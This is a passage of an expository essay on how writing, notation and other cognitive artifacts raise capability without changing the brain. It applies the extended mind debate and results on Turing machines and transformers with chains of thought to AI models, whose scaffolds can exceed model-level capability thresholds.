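# Writing, notation and other cognitive artifacts: how capability grows while the brain, or the model, stays the same

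## The claim that capability can grow while the brain stays the same

A cognitive artifact is something people have made that stores, displays or transforms information for use in thinking, such as a shopping list, a map, a calendar, an abacus or a page of written numerals. People with roughly the same inherited brains went from counting on their fingers to modern science, and on a common reading of that history, much of the gain came from writing, notation and records kept outside their heads. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have argued for decades about how far that reading is right. The question now also matters for AI, because a model stays the same from one day to the next while people attach notes, tools and other software to it. Some AI safety rules depend on what the model is, or what it can do on its own. If capability can grow a great deal while the model stays the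 same, rules that cover only the model can fail to account for that growth.

### Norman's definition and his two viewpoints

The psychologist Donald Norman brought the term "cognitive artifact" into use in a 1991 book chapter. Norman (1992), in *Design principles for cognitive artifacts*, repeats the core of the definition, which is that cognitive artifacts are devices people make to hold, show or work on information, and that their purpose is to "serve a representational function". This means they stand for something else, as the lines on a map stand for streets. The 1991 wording adds that they "affect human cognitive performance". Brey (2005), in *The Epistemology and Ontology of Human-Computer Interaction*, counts clocks, thermometers and newspapers as cognitive artifacts, but not hammers or cars. Brey excludes even a hammer that someone leaves on the coffee table as a reminder of an unfinished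 job, because it wasn't designed for that purpose.

Other researchers define cognitive artifacts differently. Hutchins (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, requires only that people made the object to aid or improve cognition, and he doubts that the category has clear boundaries. For example, Micronesian navigators use the night sky as a compass with 32 points, although people didn't make the stars. Heersmink (2013), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts*, compares four definitions and chooses one based on function alone, so a rented DVD counts if the renter leaves it on the desk as a reminder to return it. The choice of definition matters little here, since text, numerals, diagrams and notebooks qualify under all of them.

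Norman distinguished two ways of looking at an artifact in use. From the system viewpoint, we look at the person and the artifact together, and the pair performs better than the person alone. From the personal viewpoint, we look only at the person, and find the same abilities as before applied to a different task. A shopper with a list, for example, no longer has to recall a dozen items in the aisle. They read a word, look along the shelf and recognise the match, which is far easier for human memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that borrows Norman's idea, describes the list as turning recall into recognition without enlarging biological memory. The list also creates new work, because someone has to write it, bring it and remember to look at it.

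Hutchins also rejects the common idea that tools amplify the mind. Someone who writes a thing down and reads it later has done the memory task with a different set of skills, and their memory has not become stronger.

Norman, in *The Power of Representation*, a chapter of his 1993 book *Things That Make Us Smart*, has an example in which one can check that the underlying problem stays identical. Two players take turns claiming digits from 1 to 9, and neither may take a digit that has already gone. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose player A holds 8, 4 and 5, and player B holds 2 and 3. What should B take next? The arithmetic is simple, but B has to run through many sums while keeping track of who holds what. Now write the digits in a square:

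| 4 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 |

Eight sets of three different digits add up to 15, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of this square. The number game is therefore tic-tac-toe. A already has 4 and 5 on the diagonal 4, 5, 6, so B must take the 6. Every legal move and winning position in one game has a counterpart in the other. The players' brains are the same in both games, but the square turns a hard problem into one that a child can solve at a glance.

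Norman adds that the arithmetic version is easier for a computer program. The program can check a sum directly, but it has to work out the marks' relative positions to find a straight line. How much an artifact helps therefore depends on what its user is already good at, and a notation that suits people may not suit a machine.

Psychologists study the everyday use of such aids as cognitive offloading. *Offloading items from memory* uses Risko and Gilbert's definition of offloading as physical action that changes what a task requires so that it demands less of the mind. This definition is close to the personal viewpoint. The system viewpoint also has support. In the reminder studies that *Get the unbalance right* summarises, offloading usually improved performance on the task at hand, and people offloaded more than they needed to. Neither viewpoint covers how using a tool for months affects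 a person. Finding out requires taking the tool away and testing the user again. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) classifies artifacts by how much of the gain remains without the tool.

### Three meanings of "the same brain"

The claim that capability grew while the brain stayed the same can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim that the brain stays the same may mean that the genes stay the same. On this reading, a child born today starts life with much the same brain as a child born five thousand years ago. Norman makes this claim in *A day in the life of superman-machine*, where he writes that people "have not evolved in significant ways throughout recorded history". The rapid spread of literacy shows why it is plausible. Heersmink, in *History of Memory Artifacts*, cites estimates that 85 percent of people over fifteen were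 illiterate in 1800 and that 85 percent were literate in 2010. Natural selection could hardly have turned most of humanity into readers in those eight or nine generations, so the difference must lie almost entirely in what people learned.

The claim that the brain stays the same may mean that human genes have not changed, or that the wiring in one adult's brain has not changed, which is a much stronger claim. Brains change with use, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that learning to read reorganises the visual cortex. Identical twins, only one of whom can read, have the same genes but different brains. Norman moves from the first meaning to the second within a few lines. He says that people have not evolved, then adds that a calculator acts outside the body and that the power of the unaided mind has not changed. That is surely right after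 an afternoon with a calculator, but whether it is right after twenty years is an empirical question, which the absence of genetic change does not answer. Hutchins agrees that artifacts do not directly amplify abilities, but he still expects side effects, because people develop the skills they exercise with an artifact and the skills it displaces may weaken.

"Stays the same" can have a more exact meaning for an AI model than for a human brain. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Ordinary use after training doesn't change them, and anyone with access to the files can check that every number is the same after a year of use. Learning to read alters a person's visual cortex, but nothing comparable happens in the model unless its developer trains it again. Because a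 language model has absorbed an enormous quantity of text before anyone hands it a notebook, it is more like a literate adult than a newborn.

### Weights, scaffolds and thresholds

A model answers a question using its weights and the text in front of it. The context window limits the length of that text, and an unaided model carries little or nothing over from one session to the next. The most modest remedy is a chain of thought, intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back before answering. Developers go further with a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, notes and memory.

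Zhou and colleagues describe a model that has to add a feature to a large body of code. Without a scaffold, the model must keep the layout of the code, the project's conventions and the state of the work together in one fragile prompt. With a scaffold, software retrieves stored notes about the project, loads written instructions for routine procedures, sets the format of the model's tool calls, and checks the results. The weights may be the same in both cases, but the task reaches the model in a different form. This applies Norman's personal viewpoint to a machine. The review compares the sequence of speech, writing, printing and digital computing with a shift in AI engineering, in which developers first looked for capability in the weights, then in the text they gave the model, and now increasingly in the scaffold.

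A model-level threshold is a rule or commitment that takes effect when a model has a certain property. The property can be training compute, which some laws use and which is the total amount of arithmetic that went into setting the weights. It can also be a score on tests of capability, such as finding security flaws in software. A scaffold written after training can't change the model's training compute. But a test score always measures the model together with some scaffold, because testers have to give the model a prompt and often give it tools as well. Trying to bring out the most the model can do is called elicitation, and a strong model gets a low score if the testers put little effort into it.

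### The argument in steps

The case for taking human history as a warning about such thresholds runs as follows.

1. Human capability has grown enormously over the past several thousand years.
2. The brains that people inherit changed little over that time.
3. Cognitive artifacts carried much of the growth.
4. People can also give artifacts to a model whose weights stay fixed.
5. So a measurement of the model alone does not bound what it can do with artifacts.

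The last step needs less support than the list suggests. Write $P(w,s)$ for how well a model with weights $w$ performs some task with scaffold $s$. Testers try a set of scaffolds $T$ and record the best result. Later users can choose from a larger set $S$, which contains everything in $T$ along with scaffolds that nobody has yet invented. Then

$$\max_{s \in T} P(w,s) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} P(w,s).$$

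The test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and only an argument about the untried scaffolds could show that it is also an upper bound. This holds for any model and doesn't depend on the history of writing. But it leaves open how large the gap is between the test result and the model's full capability. There may be no gap, and a gap of two percent would not concern anyone who sets thresholds. The first three premises support the possibility of a large gap by giving a precedent, in which people with cognitive tools became able to do vastly more than people without them while the inherited brain barely changed. A reader could accept all three premises and still doubt that models stand to gain as much.

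The conclusion can also be true for a trivial reason. A scaffold might contain a second, stronger program that solves the problem while the first model copies out the answer. High performance would then reveal almost nothing about $w$, just as reading a result off a calculator shows no skill at long division. The argument is persuasive when the artifact leaves the user real work to do, as paper does. Total performance may matter more than its source to someone worried about harm, but the source matters a good deal to someone deciding which models a rule should cover, because the rule has little point if any weak model would have done as well in the same scaffold.

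The evidence for the first premise, that capability has grown, comes from archaeology and the historical record. "Capability" is ambiguous here, because a society can do more by having more people and dividing their labour, even if no single member solves problems better than an ancestor did. The second premise, that the brain has stayed the same, needs genetic evidence, especially DNA from ancient skeletons. Brain scans of people who learn to read provide evidence about wiring, which this premise doesn't cover.

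The third premise, a causal claim about thousands of years, is the hardest to establish. Norman holds a bold version of it, on which societies without writing lack mathematics and science because they cannot develop them without artifacts. In the same passage he remarks that these societies also have less formal schooling. If writing and schools tend to come together, simply comparing literate and non-literate societies cannot show which of them caused the difference. There are also rival explanations. According to Hohol, Wołoszyn and Brożek (2021), in *Making Cognitive Niches Explicit*, cognitive scientists have traditionally explained cumulative culture, the build-up of inventions over generations, by social learning and creativity, and more recently by the technical reasoning of individuals. Hohol and colleagues want the explanation to include external representations as well as what goes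 on inside heads. One of their own cases is hard to fit into any account that begins with writing. The poets who first composed and passed on the Homeric epics most likely could not write, and instead fitted stock phrases into the slots of the verse, so that a pattern in spoken language served as a record.

Two kinds of study can get closer to the cause. Some researchers compare peoples who differ in literacy or in their words for numbers, and look for places where writing and schooling don't always occur together. Others run experiments in which the same people, or randomly assigned groups, work with different artifacts. The experiments isolate the artifact's effect far better, but they last only minutes or weeks, so applying their results to historical change requires further argument.

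As for the fourth premise, developers already attach tools to models every day. The open questions are whether a fixed mechanism gains anything fundamental from external storage, and how much actual models gain. The first is a question for the theory of computation, and answering the second takes experiments that hold the weights constant and vary the scaffold.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, using the example of Otto, a man who relies on one for his memories. If they are right, "the model alone" may be the wrong thing to measure. The numbered argument does not depend on so strong a thesis. Zhou and colleagues also cite Clark and Chalmers, but only for the practical point that designers choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, and that this choice affects how well the whole system performs.

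## The philosophical argument: when a tool counts as part of a mind

The extended mind thesis holds that some tools outside the body can be literally part of a person's mind. This goes further than Norman's system viewpoint, on which a shopper and a list do a job together. Someone can accept Norman's view and still say, as most people would, that the shopper does the thinking and the list only helps. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known defence of the thesis. According to a note under the title, the two philosophers are listed in order of how strongly they believe it, with Clark first.

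### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with three people who look at shapes on a screen and judge whether each would fit into a socket. The first has to imagine the shape turning. The second can do that or press a button that turns the shape on the screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a brain implant that turns the image as fast as the computer does. Most readers will count the implant's work as part of the third person's thinking. The button sets off the same computation, and the main difference is that the implant is inside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that this difference can't settle whether the button's work is also part of thinking, because whether the mind ends at the skull is the very question in dispute.

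The first two cases are real. In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while doing it in the head takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to get it into position. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

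Clark and Chalmers draw what is now called the parity principle from such cases. They argue that, while someone works on a task, any part of the world that does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head is part of the thinking for as long as it does that job.

### Otto's notebook

The Tetris cases concern processes. To show that beliefs can also lie outside the head, Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address there and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind, since most of a person's beliefs sit unused in memory at any moment. Clark and Chalmers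 say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the entry in his notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers.

The obvious objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that one could equally say Inga first believes that her memory holds the address, then consults her memory, then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody describes her like that, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory.

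Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is constantly available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They are unsure about the fourth condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without ever noticing, and Clark's later list leaves it out. By the other three, a book in Clark's home library does not count as part of his mind. Neither does looking things up on Google with a phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find.

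These conditions exclude most of the records that science depends on. A chemist who reads a stranger's paper may check it, doubt it and never open it again. So even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, his case covers only a small part of the historical growth in capability. They also suggest that the intellectual explosion in recent evolutionary time may owe as much to the way language extends thinking as to any change inside the head, but they give no historical evidence for this.

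### Objections and replies

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a thing can interact closely with a thinker without doing any of the thinking. Lawrence Shapiro, reviewing their work, points out that he may be unable to dig a hole without a shovel, but his muscles don't extend into it.

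Clark replies that nobody thinks the notebook would be a cognitive system by itself. A single neuron wouldn't be one either, yet it belongs to a system that thinks. This answers the pencil example, but Clark still needs a reason to think that Otto's notebook is more like the neuron than the shovel. Adams and Aizawa argue that it isn't, because marks on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning without it. Clark answers that someone can picture the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, whose meaning is also a convention, and that doing so is plainly thinking. He also points out that Adams and Aizawa concede that they don't know how far every part of a thought process must have meaning of its own. *The bounds of cognition* (Adams and Aizawa, 2001) accepts that thinking could extend beyond the body, and argues only that nobody has shown that it does.

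Robert Rupert argues instead that cognition is embedded in its surroundings but does not extend into them. People rely heavily on props, but the thinking still happens inside the person. One argument for distinguishing props from cognition comes from experiments on memory. People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and what they learned earlier interferes with what they learn next. There is no reason to expect a list in a notebook to lose its middle items. So if human memory is the standard, the notebook isn't memory. Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, takes these examples from Rupert and from Adams and Aizawa, though he doubts that any of them would rest their case on the argument in this simple form.

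Wheeler replies that parity never required the notebook to match a human brain in such detail. Clark imagines Martians who store printed words as images and read them back later. Their memory would have different quirks from ours, but we would still call it memory.

Some critics also complain that the parity principle begs the question. It takes a judgement about something in the head and applies it to something outside, which seems to assume that location makes no difference. Wheeler thinks the critics risk begging the question themselves. The thought experiment moves a process inside the skin and changes nothing else, so anyone who says that this makes it thinking has assumed what they set out to prove. But he admits that the principle needs an independent standard of what counts as thinking. Clark would rely on our ordinary sense of it. Wheeler objects that our ordinary sense already places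 thinking inside the skin, and wants a scientific theory that is neutral about location, although he doesn't supply one in this paper. Without such a theory, the principle shows that critics need a better reason than location, but it can't show that they have none.

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, accepts that Otto's notebook and his stored beliefs are on a par, but concludes that neither is part of his mind. She holds that, strictly speaking, a mind includes only what is going on in it at the moment, so Inga's unused memory of the address is no more part of her mind than the notebook is part of Otto's. One of her reasons is a case in which Otto shares the notebook with his twin, Ingo. If the notebook held beliefs, the twins would share the same beliefs, although we normally suppose that each person has special access to their own mind. Clark replies that such private access may be only an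 accident of how brains work, since a future device might let one person read another's memories. Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like Gertler's and thought it extreme because it reduces a person to a bundle of passing states. Parity alone can't decide between the two views, and the choice depends on what one wants the word "mind" to explain.

### Artifacts that work unlike the brain

Later defenders of the thesis, including Richard Menary and John Sutton, put less weight on parity. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, summarises their view that a tool can matter because it does something the brain does badly or can't do at all. Her example is Evelyn Tribble's research on actors at the Globe Theatre, who had to keep an enormous number of parts ready to perform and were helped by props, plot diagrams and positions on the stage. Sutton remarks that such aids "are nothing like" the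 brain's memory mechanisms, which in his view is why they helped.

This "complementarity" version treats the memory experiments as support rather than as an objection. A written list keeps the middle items that people tend to forget, which is a good reason to write down a long list. (David Krakauer uses the term "complementary artifacts" differently, for tools that leave their users more able after the tools are gone.) Complementarity also fits the history of writing and notation better than parity does, since a page that only did what memory does would add little beyond extra room.

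But if tools can be quite unlike the brain, resemblance to it can't be what makes them part of a mind. Osler prefers to speak of degrees of integration, which depend on factors such as how freely information passes between person and tool, how lasting the link is, and how far the person trusts the tool. Otto's notebook scores high on all of these, and a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores lower. This approach leaves no clear point at which a tool becomes part of the mind.

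### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Edwin Hutchins avoids the question of where one person's mind ends by studying a whole cockpit. A jet's wings are shaped for fast flight and can't hold the plane up at landing speed, so the crew extend panels called slats and flaps to reshape them as the plane slows. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. Flying more slowly than that brings the wing closer to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them. The crew therefore need to know several speeds at one of the busiest times of the flight.

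Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keep track of their minimum speeds as they slow down to land. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have less to do, the pilot who isn't flying reads the plane's weight from a display and opens a booklet of printed cards at the matching page. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out, and so on down to 128 for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot props the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Then each pilot slides small markers called speed bugs around the edge of their own airspeed dial to the matching speeds.

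Later, when the needle nears a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next setting. Neither pilot has to recall the number, or even read it off the dial. On the final approach, they use another marker, the orange "salmon bug", to show the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide at that part of the dial, so if the needle points to any part of it, the plane is within five knots of the target. Pilots discovered this use for the width, which the engineers hadn't chosen for that purpose.

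Hutchins argues that the bugs, like written notes, don't strengthen anyone's memory. The pilots judge whether two marks are close together instead of remembering a speed and comparing it with a reading. He says that the cockpit, meaning the two pilots together with the cards and dials, remembers the speeds. By "remembers" he means that the system creates a record, keeps it and later uses it to guide action. One can reject that use of the word and still accept his account of how the work gets done.

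The pilots' skill remains essential, since a passenger who didn't know which flap setting went with each bug couldn't use them. Hutchins had watched crews on more than 100 flights and also drew on airline manuals. His description explains how people and instruments can together have an ability that doesn't belong to the people alone. But he doesn't compare crews with and without speed bugs, so his description doesn't show how many mistakes the bugs prevent.

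### Generative AI in the notebook's place, and in Otto's

Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, applies his view to people who work with AI, with the person in Otto's place and the AI in the notebook's. He writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answers without checking them comes closer to meeting the condition of automatic endorsement than someone who searches the web critically. But a closely integrated tool can still make its user's work worse. Osler points out that an AI system can bring its errors into the user's own thinking, and gives the example of a New York lawyer whose legal brief contained citations that ChatGPT had made up.

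Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, put a language model in Otto's place. Their system, Digital Andy, has a database of 58 of Clark's publications, cut into passages. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. The model's weights stay the same. They tested the system in 2023 with an OpenAI model. Asked about "wideware", a term from Clark's work, the model replied that it didn't know the word when it had no passages, but gave a good answer when it had them. It also did well without the passages when they told it to answer as Andy Clark, so its training data probably included some of his work. A question about Clark's cat, Lolo, was a better test of what the passages added, because the model could answer it only when the program supplied the right paragraph from one of his books.

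Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not have an extended mind, because Otto consults his notebook himself, while the model only receives what the separate program has looked up. They note in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them don't all agree on how much it matters. The objection doesn't apply to a model that decides when to search, as today's AI agents routinely do.

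### What a threshold on capability needs

If the model, rather than the separate program, had decided to look up Clark's cat, Digital Andy could have counted as an extended system on the lead author's view. But the model would have given the same answer if it had received the same paragraph. So whether a tool is part of a mind is a separate question from what its user can do with it.

Philosophers on both sides agree that tools can increase what people can do. Shapiro grants that he might be unable to dig the hole without the shovel. Kim Sterelny, another critic, denies that the brain and its tools form a single cognitive system, but according to Clark he agrees that tools greatly increase the power of human thought. Where the mind ends may matter a good deal for ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with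 the person, in which case stealing Otto's notebook would be closer to an injury than a theft. But a threshold on capability does not depend on where the mind ends, because Otto can find the museum with his notebook and would struggle without it, whether or not the notebook is part of his mind.

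## The theory of computation: what a fixed mechanism gains from paper

Otto needs his notebook because his memory is failing, but people with excellent memories also use paper for long division. The theory of computation explains exactly what they gain. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to define which numbers someone could calculate by following fixed rules. At the time, a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing justified his definition by describing such a person working on squared paper.

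### A person with limited memory and plenty of paper

Turing assumed that a person calculating on paper divided into squares uses finitely many symbols, sees only a limited number of squares at once, and has finitely many "states of mind". Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so people compare them a few digits at a time. What the person does next depends only on their state of mind and the symbols in view. They change a symbol or look at a nearby square, and perhaps enter a new state of mind. A machine could follow the same rules. Such a machine, now called a Turing machine, has finitely many internal states and an endless paper tape.

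Turing argued that a person with a limited number of states of mind can still do difficult calculations by putting more marks on the tape instead of keeping a more complicated state of mind. He also imagined a person who does one step, goes away and forgets the whole job. Before leaving, they write a note with instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. The note takes the place of the state of mind, so the calculation can continue even though the person remembers nothing. Developers use much the same method when they have an AI agent write notes for its next session.

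Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Any machine's rules can be written on a tape as a string of symbols, and a "universal" machine reads those rules and carries them out. Its mechanism never changes, so everything new it does comes from the tape. But someone still has to work out the right rules and write them down.

Emil Post arrived at nearly the same design independently in 1936. In his paper, reprinted in *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989), a worker marks and erases boxes by following a fixed list of directions. Post wanted his account to have "psychological fidelity" as well as logical power. He treated the idea that such workers can carry out every possible calculation as a hypothesis that needs continual checking, and Turing accepted that arguments for it must ultimately rest on intuition. But Turing proved that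 paper has limits, since no machine, with any amount of tape, can decide for every formula in a standard system of logic whether it has a proof.

### Matching brackets with and without a tally

To see what paper adds, suppose a device has $k$ internal states and no paper. It reads a row of brackets once, from left to right, and has to report whether they match. They match in (()()), but not in (() or )(.

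No device with $k$ states can check every row of brackets nested up to $k$ deep. There are $k+1$ rows that contain only opening brackets and have lengths $0, 1, 2, \dots, k$. The device has only $k$ states, so at least two of these rows, with lengths $i < j$, must leave it in the same state. If $i$ closing brackets are added to each, the first row matches, while the second still has $j - i$ brackets open. But the device gives the same answer to both, because it read the same symbols from the same state, so one of the answers is wrong. Adding states only raises the depth at which the device fails.

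With a tally sheet, the device can check brackets nested to any depth using only a handful of states. It adds a stroke for each opening bracket and rubs one out for each closing bracket. The brackets fail to match if it has to rub out a stroke when none is left, or if any strokes remain at the end. If there are several kinds of bracket, the device copies each opening bracket instead of making a stroke, and compares each closing bracket with the last copy left on the sheet before rubbing that copy out.

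The notation also affects how much the device must write. Recording a depth of one million takes a million tally strokes but only seven decimal digits, although digits require rules for carrying and borrowing.

For any fixed depth, a device with enough states could solve the problems without paper, and a device with paper also has a limit, because real paper runs out. But as the problems get harder, a device without paper needs more states, while one with paper needs only more sheets. This matters for a model with fixed weights, because people can give it more paper without changing it.

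### A language model as the fixed mechanism

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, points out that a model with a bounded context window and no randomness is a finite-state device, like the bracket checker without its tally. But with 50,000 possible tokens, a window of 4,096 tokens has about $10^{19{,}247}$ possible contents. We can therefore infer little about which everyday tasks a model can do from knowing that its number of states is finite.

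Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory without changing its weights. The memory is a set of named entries. A short program fetches a prompt from it, fills in the stored values that the prompt refers to, and sends the result to the model. The program then searches the reply for simple commands, such as storing a 1 in a certain place, carries them out and fetches the next prompt. Together, the prompts make the model imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state has its own prompt, which gives the model a reply to make. In all but one state, the prompt also gives a different reply for when the current square holds a 1. This makes 29 cases to check, and the model gave the correct output in all of them. Since no other case ever comes up, the system can run any program if it has unlimited memory.

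In each case the model only has to pick the right one of two short strings, while the program does the storing and counting. Anything else that got the 29 cases right would be just as universal with the same memory, so universality doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Although the task is simple, the model's behaviour was brittle. Schuurmans had no success with some other models, and he couldn't get reliable answers to prompts of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

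Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) acknowledged in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that the outside program had done part of the computing, and they removed it. In their design, another Google model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, uses its own output as paper. It reads a small window at the front of a long string and adds its reply to the far end, and then the window moves along by one symbol. Eventually the window reaches those replies, and the model reads what it wrote. The researchers proved that 2,027 rules of this kind are enough to imitate the same 15-state machine, and the model applied every rule correctly with one fixed prompt. The string still has to be stored outside the window, and chatbots don't normally work through text this way.

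A more general result relates the power of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, to the length of their window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size, with a window of length $s(n)$ for inputs of length $n$, can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with a tape of length proportional to $s(n)$. The window must be at least as long as the input. Lengthening the window therefore helps the transformer in the same way that more paper helps Turing's human computer.

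A real model's window, however, has a fixed length. *Position* (2026) argues that proofs in which the window or the numerical precision grows with the input describe a family of systems, one for each input length, rather than a single fixed model. A real model can handle longer inputs only through context management, the methods for deciding what goes into the window at each step. On this view, a claim about what "the model" can compute is incomplete unless it also specifies the context management.

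### How much the number of written steps matters

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. If the model answers immediately, it goes through the same number of stages for a long problem as for a short one. A chain of thought adds stages, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Theorists measure this gain using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the table, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

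| Class | Problems in it |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, but the circuits may also use gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1 |
| L | Those that a Turing machine can solve with working space proportional to the logarithm of the input length |
| NL | The same, but the machine may guess, and the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes |
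| P | Those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

Each class contains the ones above it. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰, but whether P is larger than TC⁰ was still an open question in August 2026 (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026). Many statements about what transformers can't do therefore depend on conjectures that are widely believed but unproved.

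Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ stand for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on inputs of length $n$. They proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).$$

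The left half means that a transformer can do whatever a Turing machine does in $t(n)$ steps by writing one token per step. It can't erase anything, so each token records a change to the tape. The transformer finds a square's current contents by looking back for the most recent change to that square. The right half limits the transformer to problems that a Turing machine could solve with roughly $t(n) + \log n$ squares of working tape.

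Without written steps, transformers stay within TC⁰. A chain of steps that grows logarithmically with the input, to about 20 steps for a million tokens, adds little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal placed transformers with such chains within L, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list a stronger result that keeps them within TC⁰. A linear chain, about a million steps for the same input, is enough to imitate any finite-state device. A transformer that answers at once cannot imitate all such devices if a standard conjecture is true. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. But $n^2$ steps for a million tokens is a trillion, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

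Their constructions use a slightly modified transformer. They prove that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean that training would find them.

### Agents that leave a trail

If paper can take the place of internal states, an agent with good records should need less memory of its own. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, prove a version of this. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different, earlier observation. For example, a reader called Alice folds the corner of a page whenever she stops reading. When she sees a folded page, she can be sure that she saw it unfolded before. Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns any history $H$ that includes an artifact. It is always possible to find another history, $H'$, that is one observation shorter and for which

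$$\mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H') = \mathbb{I}(O_{t+1}; H),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ measures how much the history reveals about the next observation, $O_{t+1}$. The agent can forget one observation and predict the next just as well. That is a small saving, though it grows with the number of artifacts that point to different observations, and the proof requires the artifacts to be perfectly reliable.

Martin and colleagues also used rewards to train simple programs to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. With the shortest path visibly marked on the floor, a program with 16 adjustable weights for each action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because whoever drew the path had already solved the problem, and the 64-weight program was too small to reach the goal without a path. Programs of this type needed at least 256 weights to do that.

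A fairer test used a fading trail that the program left behind as it moved. A program with 256 weights and its own trail did at least as well as a larger one without a trail. This supports the claim that a smaller mechanism can be enough when its surroundings keep a record. It doesn't show that a fixed mechanism gains from a record, because the program learned its weights with the trail present.

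### Whether training can move the gain into the weights

If training could always teach a model to do alone what it does with a harness, testers could measure the trained model and ignore the harness. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) test whether training can do this. They train a student on written records of the work of a teacher, which is a model in a harness. The student must then solve the same kind of problem without the harness.

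The first proof is about finding a route. Given $N$ places joined by one-way roads, the problem is to decide whether any route leads from a place $s$ to a place $t$. The model only checks whether there is a road from $u$ to $v$, which amounts to looking up one entry in a table and lies in AC⁰. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached. It uses the model to check for roads from the newest places to places not yet on the list, adds any new places it finds, and repeats until there are none. It never needs more than $N^2$ checks, and its notes take about $3N$ bits. For 1,000 places, that is at most a million checks and about 3,000 bits, less than 400 bytes.

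The student has to answer from the whole map, and this route-finding problem is NL-complete, which means that an AC⁰ translation can turn any problem in NL into a route-finding problem. Under standard assumptions about precision, a student with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. If it could solve every route-finding problem, all of NL would fall within TC⁰. The theorem assumes that NL does not fall within TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. On that assumption, no such student can match the harness on all inputs.

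A logarithmic chain of thought doesn't help the student. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols and $c \log_2 n$ steps, the number of possible chains is

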